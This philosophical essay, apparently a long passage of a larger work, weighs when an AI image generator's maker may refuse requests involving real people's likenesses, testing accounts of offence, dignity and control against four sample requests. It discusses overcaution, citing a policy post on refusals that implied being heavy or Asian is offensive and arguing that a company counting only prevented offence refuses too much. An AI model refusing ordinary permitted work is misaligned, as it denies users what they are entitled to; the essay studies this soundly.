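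In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website shut on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists September 24 as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on the model. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to bring the model back. It was negotiating with a start-up that wanted to turn the model into a tool for film-makers, but they had not agreed terms.

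Feinberg's procedure fairly clearly favours refusing to make the video of King robbing a shop. The video would deeply upset his children and offend many other people, especially because it draws on a racist stereotype. Most viewers could swipe past it, but relatives have a harder time avoiding such videos when strangers send them directly, as happened to Williams. A daughter would not have to be unusually sensitive to be distressed at seeing her murdered father play a thief. The user would get a few seconds' amusement, which an invented character could also have provided.

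The same procedure does not support all of OpenAI's pause. A respectful video of King for a school project would have offended few people and might have taught the pupil's classmates something. If OpenAI had wanted only to prevent offence, it could have tried to block demeaning videos and allow the rest. A total pause fits better with the company's stated reason, that families should control how others use a likeness. It was also easier to enforce, since a filter can detect King's name and face more reliably than disrespect.

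### Relatives' offence, posthumous harm and posthumous dignity

The families' complaint can mean several things, and they have different consequences for what a company should refuse.

If the problem is the relatives' offence, protection should fade as the people who knew the dead person die. This seems right for Julius Caesar, whom no living person mourns. But the offence theory would leave someone who died without family or friends almost unprotected. It would also remove much of the objection to a degrading video if the person's children found it funny. And it fits poorly with what Williams said, because she asked people to spare her but also appealed to what her father would have wanted.

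If the harm is posthumous, the victim is King himself, whose interest in his good name survived his death, according to Feinberg. Some philosophers object that nothing can make a life go worse once it has ended, and that a dead person has no condition left to worsen. Feinberg replied that the victim is the person who was once alive and cared about being remembered well. Even if that reply succeeds, it explains only part of this case. Few viewers would have believed that King robbed a grocery store, so the videos may have done little damage to people's beliefs about him. But they could still have changed what he stands for by making a mocking image of him more familiar than his speeches.

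On the dignity reading, the harm is that users degraded King by making him act out a racist stereotype for fun, even if nobody was deceived and no relatives were upset. The law already gives dead bodies similar protection. *Dead Bodies as Quasi Persons* (2024), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, describes rules that protect the dead against visual, physical and sexual abuse, and treats them as protections of dignity. The comparison is imperfect because a video does not touch anybody's remains, but visual abuse is at least close to what happened here.

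Dignity best explains why the grocery store video was objectionable while a respectful school video was not. The relatives' offence is a further reason to act quickly when they complain, but it does not show that they should decide every case.

### Whether a family's objection should be decisive

*Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) discusses a similar case from China. In March 2024, AI videos of dead celebrities circulated on video platforms there, including one of Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video taken down. The greeting was mild, so degrading content explains his objection less well than it explains the King family's. He seems to have objected mainly to strangers making his son speak at all.

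Shi and DiFranzo argue that no single person has full authority over a re-creation of someone who has died. The dead person may have agreed to it, relatives may have supplied photographs, and a company runs the system. As a video spreads more widely, more people can reasonably question it. They call this relational authority. A family should be able to make the company review a video, say who authorised it and explain its decision. But the family does not own the public's memory of the person and should not automatically get a veto.

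This seems a better rule for historical figures than the one OpenAI adopted. Relatives can disagree, and the heirs of a brutal ruler might want to block an accurate reconstruction of his crimes. An opt-out also works best for famous people whose estates have lawyers, though an unknown person's family may be hurt just as badly.

Reviews of this kind require that people have a way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public documents of 93 services, most of them for re-creating or commemorating dead people or pets. Only 11 described a reasonably clear process for dealing with impersonation or taking material down. Another 52 pointed to a general reporting form, 12 gave only an email address, and 18 offered no way to complain. Some of these companies may handle complaints well in private, but a relative without an account couldn't know that.

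### Discomfort and real-world harm

In March 2025, seven months before it paused the King videos, OpenAI set out a much less protective approach to offence. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the policy for its new image generator. When staff felt uneasy about "offensive" content, they asked whether the unease came from their own opinions and preferences or from potential real-world harm. Jang wrote that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create.

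Jang said the model had previously refused requests such as making a person's eyes look "more Asian" or making a person "heavier". These refusals implied that there was something offensive about looking Asian or being heavy. Some users may have wanted to mock somebody, but others may have wanted a picture that looked like themselves. A refusal can therefore cause offence as well as prevent it, and a company that counts only the offence it prevents will refuse too much.

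Jang's test is a useful check on staff, whose discomfort is weak evidence of how the public would react. But it leaves out a third possibility, that a picture harms nobody yet seriously and predictably offends many people outside the company. Anyone applying the test strictly to the King videos would have had to find a real-world harm or allow them. In their joint statement, OpenAI and the estate called the videos disrespectful, which is neither a staff preference nor, on its face, a claim about harm. This does not prove that OpenAI had abandoned the test, since it was dealing with a different product by then, but the test alone does not explain what it did.

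### Objections to the offence account

Feinberg gives little weight to offence that hardly anybody shares, which largely answers the worry that his account gives the most sensitive people a veto. Common sensitivities are a bigger problem. He does not require offence to be reasonable, so a prejudice gains weight as more people hold it. Simester and von Hirsch imagine an Alabama where convention still forbade people of different races to touch in public. An interracial couple holding hands in a park might upset nearly everyone there, but would have done nothing wrong. An image generator that only counted complaints could refuse to depict such couples.

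Simpson adds that rules against offence may produce more of it. He distinguishes raw offence, an immediate feeling of aversion, from processed offence, which develops when people reflect on that feeling and decide the conduct was intolerable. When the law treats offence as a ground for action, it encourages people to take their first reactions more seriously. Simpson admits that this is partly an empirical question and offers no measurements. A company's policy carries less authority than a law, but if people learn that angry complaints get pictures blocked, they have an obvious reason to send more.

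Offence also varies between cultures. In China, where venerating ancestors is an important tradition, companies have embraced AI re-creations of the dead, according to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025). The reaction of Qiao's father shows that this generalisation doesn't predict how a particular family will feel. A company with users everywhere will refuse a great deal if it refuses whatever seriously offends people anywhere, but if it adopts the standards of its own city, it imposes them on everyone else. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, recalled that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, San Francisco's values seemed to be "pushed on the entire world". Different settings for different countries would help only a little, because pictures cross borders easily.

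The most serious objection is that offence may be only a sign of some other wrong. Simester and von Hirsch argue that someone who hates a stranger's garish orange tie has no complaint, because nobody owes strangers a pleasing tie. An insult is different because it treats its target with contempt, even if the target laughs it off. They conclude that offensive conduct must be wrong for some reason beyond the displeasure it causes. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, similarly defines it as conduct that treats others without due consideration or respect. On this view, the King videos were wrong because they demeaned him, and the public's anger was evidence of that.

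This objection is largely right about which pictures are wrong, but it does not follow that offence should count for nothing. If two pictures are equally demeaning and one will also distress thousands of people, there is more reason to prevent that one. Courts already take offensiveness into account. *The Offensiveness Torts* (Abraham and White, 2023) identifies three established civil wrongs that require offensive or highly offensive conduct, including intrusion on seclusion and publicising private facts. *Taking profound offence seriously* (Cohen-Almagor, 2020) argues that liberals are too reluctant to limit offensive speech. A refusal also needs less justification than the criminal penalties Feinberg had in mind.

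Widespread and reasonable offence is therefore a reason against making a picture, and a company may refuse to make the picture on that ground when it has little value and people cannot easily avoid seeing it. However common it is, offence is reasonable only if the offended people can point to something about the picture, such as an insult or an intrusion, that even someone who did not share their tastes could fairly complain about.

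### The four test requests

The account handles request 1 badly. If the picture of the colleague in underwear stays private, the colleague never sees it and feels nothing. Other people may be disgusted to know that users make such pictures, but this is the bare-knowledge offence that Feinberg hesitated to act on. The AI's maker can justify refusing because the colleague might find out and feel ashamed and angry, and the picture has too little value to outweigh that risk. But this treats the colleague's feelings as the whole problem, when the colleague would probably say that the user should never have made the picture.

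Request 2, an ordinary advertisement showing a friend, offends nobody if the friend has agreed, so the maker should produce it. A friend who has not agreed may be annoyed, but the offence would usually be mild.

The faked arrest in request 3 would infuriate many of the president's supporters. Feinberg's procedure gives their anger some weight, but political expression has enough value to outweigh it, and a person in public life has to expect hostile pictures. The risk of deceiving voters falls under the harm account instead. If makers refused pictures according to how many people they would anger, the leaders with the largest and most devoted followings would get the most protection from criticism.

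For similar reasons, the maker should grant request 4. The candidate and their voters may hate the parody, but viewers will know from the label what they are about to watch, and ridicule is a normal part of an election. The answer could change if the joke depended on a racist caricature, because it would then also insult many people who were not standing for election.

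## Refusing to protect dignity

A degrading picture that its subject never sees is a hard case for the harm and offence accounts, but not for the dignity account, on which the picture is wrong because of how it treats its subject. However, people mean at least three things by dignity, and each would lead an image maker to refuse different pictures.

### Three meanings of dignity

Immanuel Kant distinguished things, which have a price and can be replaced, from people, whose worth makes them irreplaceable. *Never Merely as a Means* quotes his rule to treat humanity always as an end and "never merely as a means". The rule allows people to use each other as means, as everyone does when they hire a plumber. On one common reading, the use becomes wrong when the user would go ahead whether or not the other person agreed. On that reading, a picture would violate someone's dignity if a user exploited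 their face without caring whether they consented. This would be true even if the picture did not look degrading and nobody else saw it, because the use is complete as soon as the picture exists.

Dignity of this kind also cannot be traded for benefits. Waldron's *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009) describes a German law, passed after the September 11 attacks, that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected the law because killing the passengers would violate their dignity, even if they were about to die anyway. By the same reasoning, a degrading video would be no more acceptable if it amused a million people than if it amused one. A company could not base its filters on such an absolute rule, because a filter strict enough to block every degrading picture would also block a huge number of innocent ones.

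Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks that what Kant described is better called worth. He sees dignity as a high rank that once belonged to nobles and bishops and that modern societies have given equally to everyone. In *Dignity and Defamation* (2009), he uses this idea to defend laws against hate speech. He is concerned with "visible, public, and semi-permanent announcements" that members of some group do not deserve equal citizenship.

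A picture breaches dignity in Waldron's sense if it presents its subject as less than an equal member of society and stays where the public can see it. An example would be a realistic fake, posted at bus stops, that shows a town's only Muslim councillor as a caged animal. The picture needs an audience because a file on one person's laptop cannot lower anybody's public standing. Waldron also distinguishes attacks on dignity from offence. De Gruyter Brill's summary of his book on hate speech gives the example of a newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist. The cartoon may offend believers, but Waldron does not count it as an attack on the group's dignity.

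The remaining meaning is freedom from degradation, and feminist philosophers have studied one kind of degradation closely under the name of objectification. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing:

- as a tool for one's own purposes
- as lacking self-determination
- as inert
- as interchangeable with other people or things
- as something that it is permissible to smash or break into
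- as something that can be owned or sold
- as something whose feelings do not count.

One of these is sometimes enough for objectification, though several usually occur together. Nussbaum's examples include three photographs that *Playboy* printed in April 1995 of the actress Nicollette Sheridan playing in a celebrity tennis tournament. Her skirt had ridden up to show her underwear, and the caption read "Why We Love Tennis". Nussbaum objects that the caption reduced a skilled player to a body for men to use. Her objection doesn't depend on fakery or nudity, since the photographs were apparently genuine and Sheridan was dressed. When someone asks an image generator for a picture, the prompt often indicates whether the person depicted is being treated this way, as the caption did here.

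Objectification, or treating a person as a thing, can happen in private. It is also not always wrong. Nussbaum argues that some forms can be harmless, or even wonderful, between partners who respect each other and consent. A couple who ask for a glamorous picture of themselves differ from a user who uploads a photograph of a colleague, even if the resulting pictures would look much the same.

### Virtual domination

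Most of Nussbaum's list applies to the colleague in request 1, but interchangeability does not, because the user could find pictures of strangers in underwear and wants this colleague. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen 2022) bases an argument on that preference. It describes the Reddit forum where deepfakes began, whose users casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. Some asked for ex-girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen call this virtual domination, an extreme form of sexual objectification aimed at a specific woman.

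One premise of Rini and Cohen's argument is that nobody in the picture has agreed to it. They find ordinary pornography hard to judge because the performers may have consented, even if it demeans women in general. With a sexual deepfake, there is no consent to weigh against the harm. When they wrote, makers usually put one woman's face on a pornographic performer's body, so Rini and Cohen counted the performer as a victim too. A current generator can invent the body, which leaves one identifiable victim. It also lets users pose the figure however they like, which Rini and Cohen feared would come next.

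The argument depends more on the other premise, that making a specific person's likeness perform on command is an exercise of power over that person. Rini and Cohen support it by noting that users insist on named women, which suggests that these users want something besides physical gratification. This evidence is ambiguous, because sexual desire is often for a particular person, and someone with an unrequited crush does not necessarily want to dominate anybody. A desire for power is easier to infer when a man orders a video of an ex-girlfriend because she left him.

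A critic could add that the user controls only a picture. If the colleague's life goes on exactly as before, the user has gained no power over what the colleague does. The argument works better as a claim that the user ignores the colleague's right to refuse sex by producing a version of the colleague who cannot refuse. This would be true of a lovesick user as well as a vengeful one. Rini and Cohen call the result a harm, but it need not set back any of the colleague's interests, so in Feinberg's terms it is a wrong that may do no harm.

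### Subordination by what a picture expresses

The philosopher Rae Langton argued in 1993 that pornography can itself subordinate women, as well as cause others to do so. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts"*, a set of philosophy of law course notes, explains her reasoning. Langton starts from J. L. Austin's observation that people do things in speaking, such as marrying, promising or giving orders. Whoever puts up a "Whites only" sign ranks black people as inferior and forbids them to enter, even before the sign keeps any customers away. Langton thinks pornography may likewise rank women as inferior and make abusing them seem legitimate.

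Acts of this kind succeed only if the speaker has authority, which is why an umpire can call a fault in tennis and a spectator who shouts the same word cannot. Usually the audience must also recognise what the speaker is doing. Langton regards it as an empirical question whether pornographers have this authority over how their viewers understand sex, and according to *How To Screw Things With Words* she claims only that her argument is coherent and plausible. *Pornography as Illocutionary Harm* (Ronzoni 2024) locates the problem in the conditions that give the speech its force rather than in its content. The claim that pornography is itself subordination was still controversial in 2025, as *What Are Oppressive Acts* on the Blog of the APA notes.

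Kirkpatrick applies Langton's idea to Öhman's case of a deepfake that only its maker can ever see, and calls making it an "expressive act of subordination". This is hard to reconcile with Langton's own conditions, because the man who makes the picture has no authority over the woman in it and no audience to recognise what he has done.

Kirkpatrick's version therefore needs a different premise, that an act can wrong someone by expressing contempt for them even in complete privacy. Some people will find this obvious, while others will think that a man who spits on a photograph of his boss at home behaves badly but doesn't wrong the boss. Sexual deepfakes are a stronger case than spitting, because the picture also uses the woman's face in a way she would be entitled to refuse. But this is the premise that Rini and Cohen also need, so the appeal to Langton adds little when the picture stays secret.

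Langton's conditions fit the company better than the user. A company has authority over what people may do with its image generator, and its users recognise that authority. If it openly allowed sexual pictures of acquaintances, it would be giving permission in Austin's sense, and its users would take this to mean that their colleagues' bodies were available to them. A company can withhold that permission whether or not a particular picture would have leaked.

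### Räsänen's consistency argument

Rini and Cohen believe that even people who accept ordinary pornography should condemn sexual deepfakes. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that accepting one and condemning the other is harder to defend than it looks. OnlyFans is a website where people sell sexual pictures and videos of themselves. Räsänen's main example is the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic deepfakes of her. He asks why making these videos would be so wrong if Meloni would have been free to make real ones.

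The obvious answer is that she did not consent. Räsänen replies with an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Making and sharing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is worse than making and sharing one in which they eat an apple.
2. Consent is missing from both, so its absence cannot explain the difference. Something about sex must explain it.
3. If sex is special because it is a private expression of love, then selling sexual videos to strangers is wrong as well.
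4. Nobody can therefore accept OnlyFans and also judge sexual deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes.

Räsänen adapts the argument from David Benatar, who made a similar case about casual sex and rape in 2002. Räsänen does not defend deepfakes or condemn sex work. People could regain consistency by condemning either more or less.

Räsänen considers several solutions to this problem. Sexual deepfakes usually do more damage than apple videos, but he answers that rape is wrong even when it does no damage. He also finds the appeal to reputational damage unsatisfying. He imagines a deeply racist society in which a fake video of someone chatting with a person of another race would ruin their reputation. One natural reaction is to blame the racism and regard the video's content as innocent. If having sex on camera is also innocent, the same reasoning should apply to sexual deepfakes. Räsänen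 also discusses the philosopher Fiona Woollard's view that rape is worse than other coercion because sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy. He thinks the best explanation for why it matters more is that sex is special, which brings back the original problem.

The best reply accepts that sex is special and rejects step 3. Something can be special because there is only one right way to do it, or because it matters greatly who decides. Kneeling is special in the second way. People kneel to pray, to propose marriage or to tie a shoelace, and none of these is shameful. But a bully who forces a classmate to kneel has done something worse than one who forces a classmate to stand in a different queue, because kneeling at someone else's command means submission. One can see this without believing that kneeling should express only religious devotion.

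Sex can work in the same way. A woman who sells videos of herself decides what she does and who may watch, while a deepfake shows her doing what someone else chose. This also answers Räsänen's point that few people would think it less wrong to deepfake an OnlyFans model than Meloni. Someone who kneels in church every day is no less humiliated when a bully makes them kneel. Kirkpatrick describes a case in which someone recreates a pornographic actor's real scene frame by frame, using a body double and the actor's face. He holds that this wrongs the actor although it reveals nothing new, which suggests that the wrong involves more than exposing something private.

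The comparison with the racist society does not undermine the reply either. In that society, the video harms its subject because viewers wrongly believe that talking to someone of another race is shameful. The objection to a sexual deepfake requires only that using someone sexually without their agreement is a recognised way of subjugating them, so it holds even if nobody thinks less of people who have sex on camera.

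Räsänen could fairly ask why sex has this meaning and eating an apple does not. It is probably partly because people have long used forced sex and forced nakedness to humiliate captives, prisoners and women in general. A meaning that rests on history could change, and if it disappeared, the reason for treating sexual deepfakes as worse would weaken. But an image maker has to consider the meaning that sexual pictures have now.

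### Whether dignity adds anything to autonomy

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin has called dignity a useless concept that adds nothing to respect for people's autonomy. Waldron answers that Macklin and the psychologist Steven Pinker attack the word because they dislike the conclusions that Catholics and other religious conservatives draw from it, such as those about stem-cell research. That may be their motive, but the concept could still be useless.

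Pinker also finds the idea of dignity contradictory, since people say both that slavery takes it away and that nothing can take it away. Waldron has a better answer. Somebody chained up by a kidnapper may still be legally free, so we can say without contradiction that they are free and demand their freedom. Similarly, a degrading picture does not lower its subject's real status, but the person who made it has failed to respect that status.

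Macklin's complaint seems right about the Kantian version of dignity, at least if using someone merely as a means amounts to using them without regard for their consent. A maker who refused pictures on that ground would refuse nearly the same ones as a maker who protected people's control over their likeness. Two cases show that protecting people from degradation is different from protecting that control.

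In one case, a man makes a realistic picture of his neighbour finishing a marathon, looking strong and happy. He does not ask her, and he keeps the picture to himself. In the other, he makes a picture of her on all fours, fully dressed and wearing a dog collar, drinking from a bowl. He shows it to two friends, who know that it is fake and think no less of her. She never finds out, and nobody treats her differently. Rini and Cohen point out that even an unbelievable fake can force its target to deny it publicly, but she never has to deny this one.

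The dog-collar picture is clearly worse than the marathon picture, although neither does any measurable damage and the man asked permission for neither. Räsänen's own method shows that lack of consent cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. The dignity account explains it, since only the dog-collar picture presents her as less than a person. But that account gives no reason to refuse the marathon picture, so anyone who objects to that picture needs the control account.

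Macklin's defenders could say that the dog-collar picture is the greater violation of autonomy because the neighbour would mind it much more. That argument covers most real cases, but it works less well for a woman with advanced dementia whose carers make a picture of her on a leash. She may no longer have any wishes about pictures, but the carers have still degraded her. Waldron notes that protections of dignity are especially important for people who are completely at the mercy of others. A defender could appeal to her earlier wishes, or replace autonomy with a broader respect for persons. But if respect for persons includes not degrading them, the two sides disagree only about whether to use the word "dignity".

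The more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as degrading, since refusing to make someone look heavier can itself be insulting, as Jang recognised. The kneeling example suggests a way to avoid that mistake. A picture degrades someone if it shows them, without their consent, as an animal, a possession or a body for others to use. Showing them as fat, disabled or poor does not degrade them, because none of these makes anyone less of a person. This test still leaves hard cases, especially in satire, since satirists have long compared politicians to animals.

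### The four test requests

Dignity gives the most direct reason to refuse request 1. The user wants to put a colleague's body on display for private pleasure and gives no sign that the colleague has consented. The promise that the picture is "only for me" makes no difference, because objectification and virtual domination can both occur without an audience. Waldron's version of dignity would not support refusing, since a picture that stays private does not affect the colleague's public standing.

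An ordinary advertisement, as in request 2, does not degrade anyone. If the friend has agreed to it, the user is also not using them merely as a means, so the maker should produce it. If the friend has not agreed, the Kantian version gives a reason to object, but the degradation version does not. Consent may not settle every question about dignity, since Kant thought people could treat even themselves merely as means (*Treating Persons as Means*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

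The faked arrest in request 3 may deceive people, but being arrested is not in itself degrading. If dignity is a rank that everyone shares, a picture of police treating a president like any other suspect fits the idea that nobody is above the law. If the user instead asked for the president naked and crawling in front of the officers, the picture would be degrading.

In request 4, the user mocks the candidate by inventing an absurd speech. Ridiculing what politicians say and stand for does not deny that they are people, so the maker should grant the request. A parody that showed the candidate in a sex act would be harder to defend under this theory. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against drawings of the politician Franz Josef Strauss as a copulating pig, partly on grounds of dignity.

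## Refusing to protect control over one's likeness

A man who secretly makes a flattering picture of his neighbour finishing a marathon does not harm, offend or degrade her. Anyone who thinks he should still have asked her first is relying on the control account. Its defenders disagree about why people should have a say over their likeness. Some of their explanations imply that he wronged her by making the picture, while others imply that he would wrong her only by showing it to someone. The difference matters to the maker of an image model because it has to decide whether to refuse before the picture exists.

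### Why not privacy?

Several philosophers do not think privacy adequately explains the neighbour's complaint, though many people would say it does. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, points out that a sexual deepfake made from a public photograph only simulates an intrusion into someone's private life.

Kirkpatrick considers the four kinds of privacy violation that the legal scholar William Prosser distinguished in 1960: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light before the public, and appropriating a name or likeness for one's own advantage. A secret deepfake made from public photographs involves no intrusion and no publicity. Kirkpatrick also doubts that someone who makes a deepfake for amusement gains the kind of advantage that appropriation requires.

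In *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, Sturino rejects stretching privacy to cover whatever feels like an invasion of it, because an unflattering film biography can feel more invasive than a fake sex video. If that feeling were enough to establish a privacy violation, powerful people could suppress a lot of journalism and comedy.

### Owning a likeness

Sturino prefers to treat a person's likeness as private property. On this view, using it without permission is a kind of theft, so whether a deepfake is wrong depends only on whether the person agreed to it, not on what it shows. Sturino regards this as an advantage and gives the example of a fake video of a celebrity having ordinary sex with their own spouse. People could argue at length about whether the video damages the celebrity's reputation, but the property argument makes that debate unnecessary.

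Sturino supports the idea with a comparison to fictional characters. Disney paid $4 billion for Marvel in 2009, and Sturino presumes it did so largely to own characters such as Spider-Man. If a company can own the likeness of Spider-Man, who cannot mind what anyone does with it, then a real person should have at least as good a claim to their own likeness.

The comparison between a person's likeness and a company's character is weaker than it looks. Companies own characters because somebody invented them, and ownership encourages people to invent more, but people have faces without any such incentive. Sturino suggests that people do put some labour into their appearance. That is true, but it would be odd if those who put in more had a stronger right against deepfakes.

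Property can also be sold permanently. If an actor in debt sold all the rights to his face, he would need the buyer's permission to make a deepfake of himself, and he could not object to anything the buyer made. Most people would think he should still have some say, which suggests that the right to one's likeness protects something more personal than an asset.

Sturino allows one exception, for uses that are vital to the public interest, such as publishing a picture of a violent suspect who is still at large. He also relies on it to defend ordinary news photographs. But a newspaper's picture of a lottery winner is hardly vital to the public interest, so the exception has to be much wider than the example of the suspect suggests. If it covers ordinary journalism, people will have to argue about the value of particular pictures, which the property theory was supposed to avoid.

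Sturino thinks the theory could go either way on pictures that nobody shares. Someone who secretly borrows a bicycle overnight wrongs its owner, even if the owner never notices. But unlike a bicycle, a person's likeness remains available to its owner no matter how many people use it at once.

### Self-representation and social identity

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, offers a different explanation, based on the connection between people's faces and who they are. The paper proposes a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others to manipulate recordings of someone's face or voice into very realistic footage that shows the person in ways they would object to. This right does not give people full control over how others portray them.

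De Ruiter bases the right partly on Kant's rule against using people merely as means. But Kant identified a person mainly with their will, which does not explain why a fake of someone's face is so disturbing. De Ruiter explains this using the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people are their bodies, rather than merely having them. Others recognise and respond to a person through their face and voice, so a fake of these is disturbing in a way that a fake of an elbow would not be. One woman told a reporter that she had desperately wanted to say "That's not me!" about a sexual deepfake of herself.

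On this account, the question is whether the person would object, not whether they have agreed. If the neighbour would be delighted with the marathon picture, the man has not violated her right to self-representation, although he has used what Sturino counts as her property. De Ruiter's question is also easier for an image maker to answer. It can safely assume that most people would object to a stranger undressing them in an image, but it cannot tell what they have agreed to.

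De Ruiter also thinks consent is not always enough to make a fake acceptable. She imagines an extremist politician whose campaign secretly orders a fake recording of him insulting a minority, in order to stir up ethnic tension and win votes. He has consented, and everyone can tell that the recording is fake. She still considers it wrong because of the campaign's intention, even though it does not wrong the politician.

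A realistic fake can also interfere with people's relationships. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whose work Kirkpatrick discusses, argue that people have a right not to have their social identity tampered with, because they have an interest in controlling their relations with others. Suppose a doctor keeps a friendly distance from patients, and someone circulates a realistic video of the doctor sobbing over a break-up. The video may not damage the doctor's reputation, but patients will treat the doctor differently, and the doctor had no say in the change.

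This right clearly covers sharing the video, but Story and Jenkins doubt that making a sexual deepfake and keeping it entirely private is inherently wrong. Their doubt fits their theory, because a hidden deepfake does not change how anyone else sees the person in it. Tampering also normally means trying to change something, and someone who keeps a deepfake hidden is not trying to change anybody's social identity.

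Kirkpatrick is not quite right that de Ruiter's account has the same limit. De Ruiter writes that a sexual deepfake would wrong its subject even if nobody else saw it, which covers a picture that a stalker sends only to his victim. This does not settle Öhman's case of the secret image, which even the victim can never see, and de Ruiter leaves the ethics of producing and ordering deepfakes to future research.

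### The forged cheque

Kirkpatrick holds that making the secret image is already wrong, and explains why with an idea from the philosopher David Owens. Suppose someone promises not to photograph a friend and then secretly does so. The friend never finds out and is no worse off. Owens thinks the photographer has still wronged the friend, because the promise gave the friend the power to decide whether taking the photograph would be permissible. Having such powers is good for people apart from anything they gain by using them, and Owens calls the interest in having them an authority interest.

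According to Kirkpatrick, people have an authority interest in their likeness, particularly in being "the sole origin of the actions and performances attributed to our identity". Even someone who does not care about their public image has this interest.

For his main argument, Kirkpatrick returns to the pornographic actor whose real scene somebody recreates with a body double. He compares the duplicate to a forged cheque to explain what is wrong with it. A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but before A can do so, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it.

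1. B wrongs A, although the cheque is for the right amount and B receives only what A owed.
2. What explains this is that B has taken over A's power to authorise the payment.
3. Whoever duplicates the actor's scene likewise takes over the actor's power to authorise a performance.
4. The duplicate therefore wrongs the actor, although its content is accurate and already public.

If the argument works, a picture is wrong because of where it comes from, not because of what it shows or who sees it. B wrongs A by forging the cheque even if B dies before cashing it, and a deepfake would likewise be wrong even if it never left its maker's computer. Labelling the deepfake as fake would not make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible.

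Step 3 is the weak point. By signing a cheque, A instructs a bank to pay, so whoever forges the signature exercises a power that belongs to A. Showing the actor's face in a video gives no such instruction. B could practise writing A's name on a notepad without wronging A, as long as B did not mean to use the signature. A deepfake that its maker labels as fake or keeps private seems closer to practising the signature than to forging a cheque.

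It also matters that the duplicated scene is sexual. Suppose someone recreates last Tuesday's weather forecast frame by frame, with a body double and the presenter's face, and keeps the result. The presenter did not authorise this performance, just as the actor did not authorise the sexual one. Yet many people would see nothing wrong with it, or would think the wrong too slight to matter. Kirkpatrick could reply that authority over some things is more important than authority over others, just as it is worse to trespass in a bedroom than in a field. This is a good reply, but it implies that what a picture shows matters.

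Benn's account begins with what the picture shows. Benn argues that sex creates a special need for consent, and that sexual images do too. Guests who have sex in a rented flat have not agreed to be filmed by a hidden camera. For the same reason, someone who turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual picture without the subject's consent wrongs them, whether or not any harm follows. Benn suggests that other uses may also require consent, such as advertising a product, illustrating an article about obesity or making someone appear to deliver a political speech.

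This seems the most defensible form of the control account because it rules out the secret sexual image without implying that every unauthorised picture is a serious wrong. It leaves the neighbour with little or no complaint about the marathon picture, but that drawback is acceptable. If a company needed permission from everyone in every picture, it could not restore a wedding photograph until it had tracked down all the guests.

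Story and Jenkins may still be right about a man who makes a sexual picture of someone else on his own computer and hides it. But a company that runs an online image generator makes the picture and gives it to another person, even if that user then keeps it hidden. An excuse meant for people who make and keep their own pictures therefore does not automatically cover the company.

### Depicting and simulating

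If every unauthorised use of a person's image wronged them, ordinary life would be full of wrongs. Kirkpatrick considers four uses that seem acceptable:

- A customer shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger with the haircut they want.
- A hobbyist uses a public photograph of a celebrity to paint a realistic portrait in oils.
- An animator draws a crude caricature of a politician in embarrassing, invented scenes.
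- Someone looks at a yearbook photograph to stimulate a private sexual fantasy.

The yearbook case is the easiest for Kirkpatrick, because a fantasy produces no new picture. He handles the other cases by distinguishing between depicting a person and simulating one. A painter or animator depicts someone by using artistic skill to interpret their appearance. The result is about the subject and is not presented as something the subject did. A deepfake program simulates someone by processing their features as raw material and generating a new performance from them. Kirkpatrick calls this algorithmic conscription, and holds that people have a right against it but no general right against being depicted.

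The distinction between simulation and depiction combines a test of how a picture was made with a test of what it purports to be, and the two can conflict. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a celebrity and asks an AI model for a portrait in oils. The portrait is a simulation by the first test, because the model processed the celebrity's features and the user needed no skill, but a depiction by the second, because nobody takes an oil painting for a recording of something the celebrity did. The tests also conflict for an AI-made cartoon.

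Taken alone, the first test has strange results. A man who spent a week on a lifelike pencil drawing of a colleague in underwear would not violate the right, but a child who asked a chatbot for a cartoon of her teacher as a wizard would. Methods of making images also overlap. Benn notes that Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and that phones can now apply a cartoon filter before taking a picture, so no unfiltered original exists. Benn argues that adding such a filter to a pornographic photograph does not remove the need for consent.

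The second test, which usually permits AI-made cartoons and paintings, works better. But it conflicts with Kirkpatrick's claim that labels make no difference, since a deepfake with a prominent label does not purport to be a recording either. It also cannot be the only test, because the colleague depicted in underwear would have much the same complaint about an AI-made oil painting as about a fake photograph. The painting is still a sexual picture of a particular person.

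Cropping out the colleague's face might not resolve the complaint. Benn thinks a picture can be of someone because it looks like them or because it derives from a photograph of them, and that derivation can be enough even if nobody could recognise them. A photograph of someone from the neck down is still a photograph of that person. Benn accepts that a picture can take too little from a photograph to count, for instance if it borrows only the colour of a single pixel, but does not say exactly how much is enough.

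Kirkpatrick also writes that a deepfake forces its subject to "speak" or "act" without their will. Taken literally, this is false, because generating a video of a president dancing does not make the president do anything. A phone with face unlock also processes its owner's features, and nobody thinks it makes the owner perform. Conversely, a good impressionist can fake a phone call from the president without processing anyone's data.

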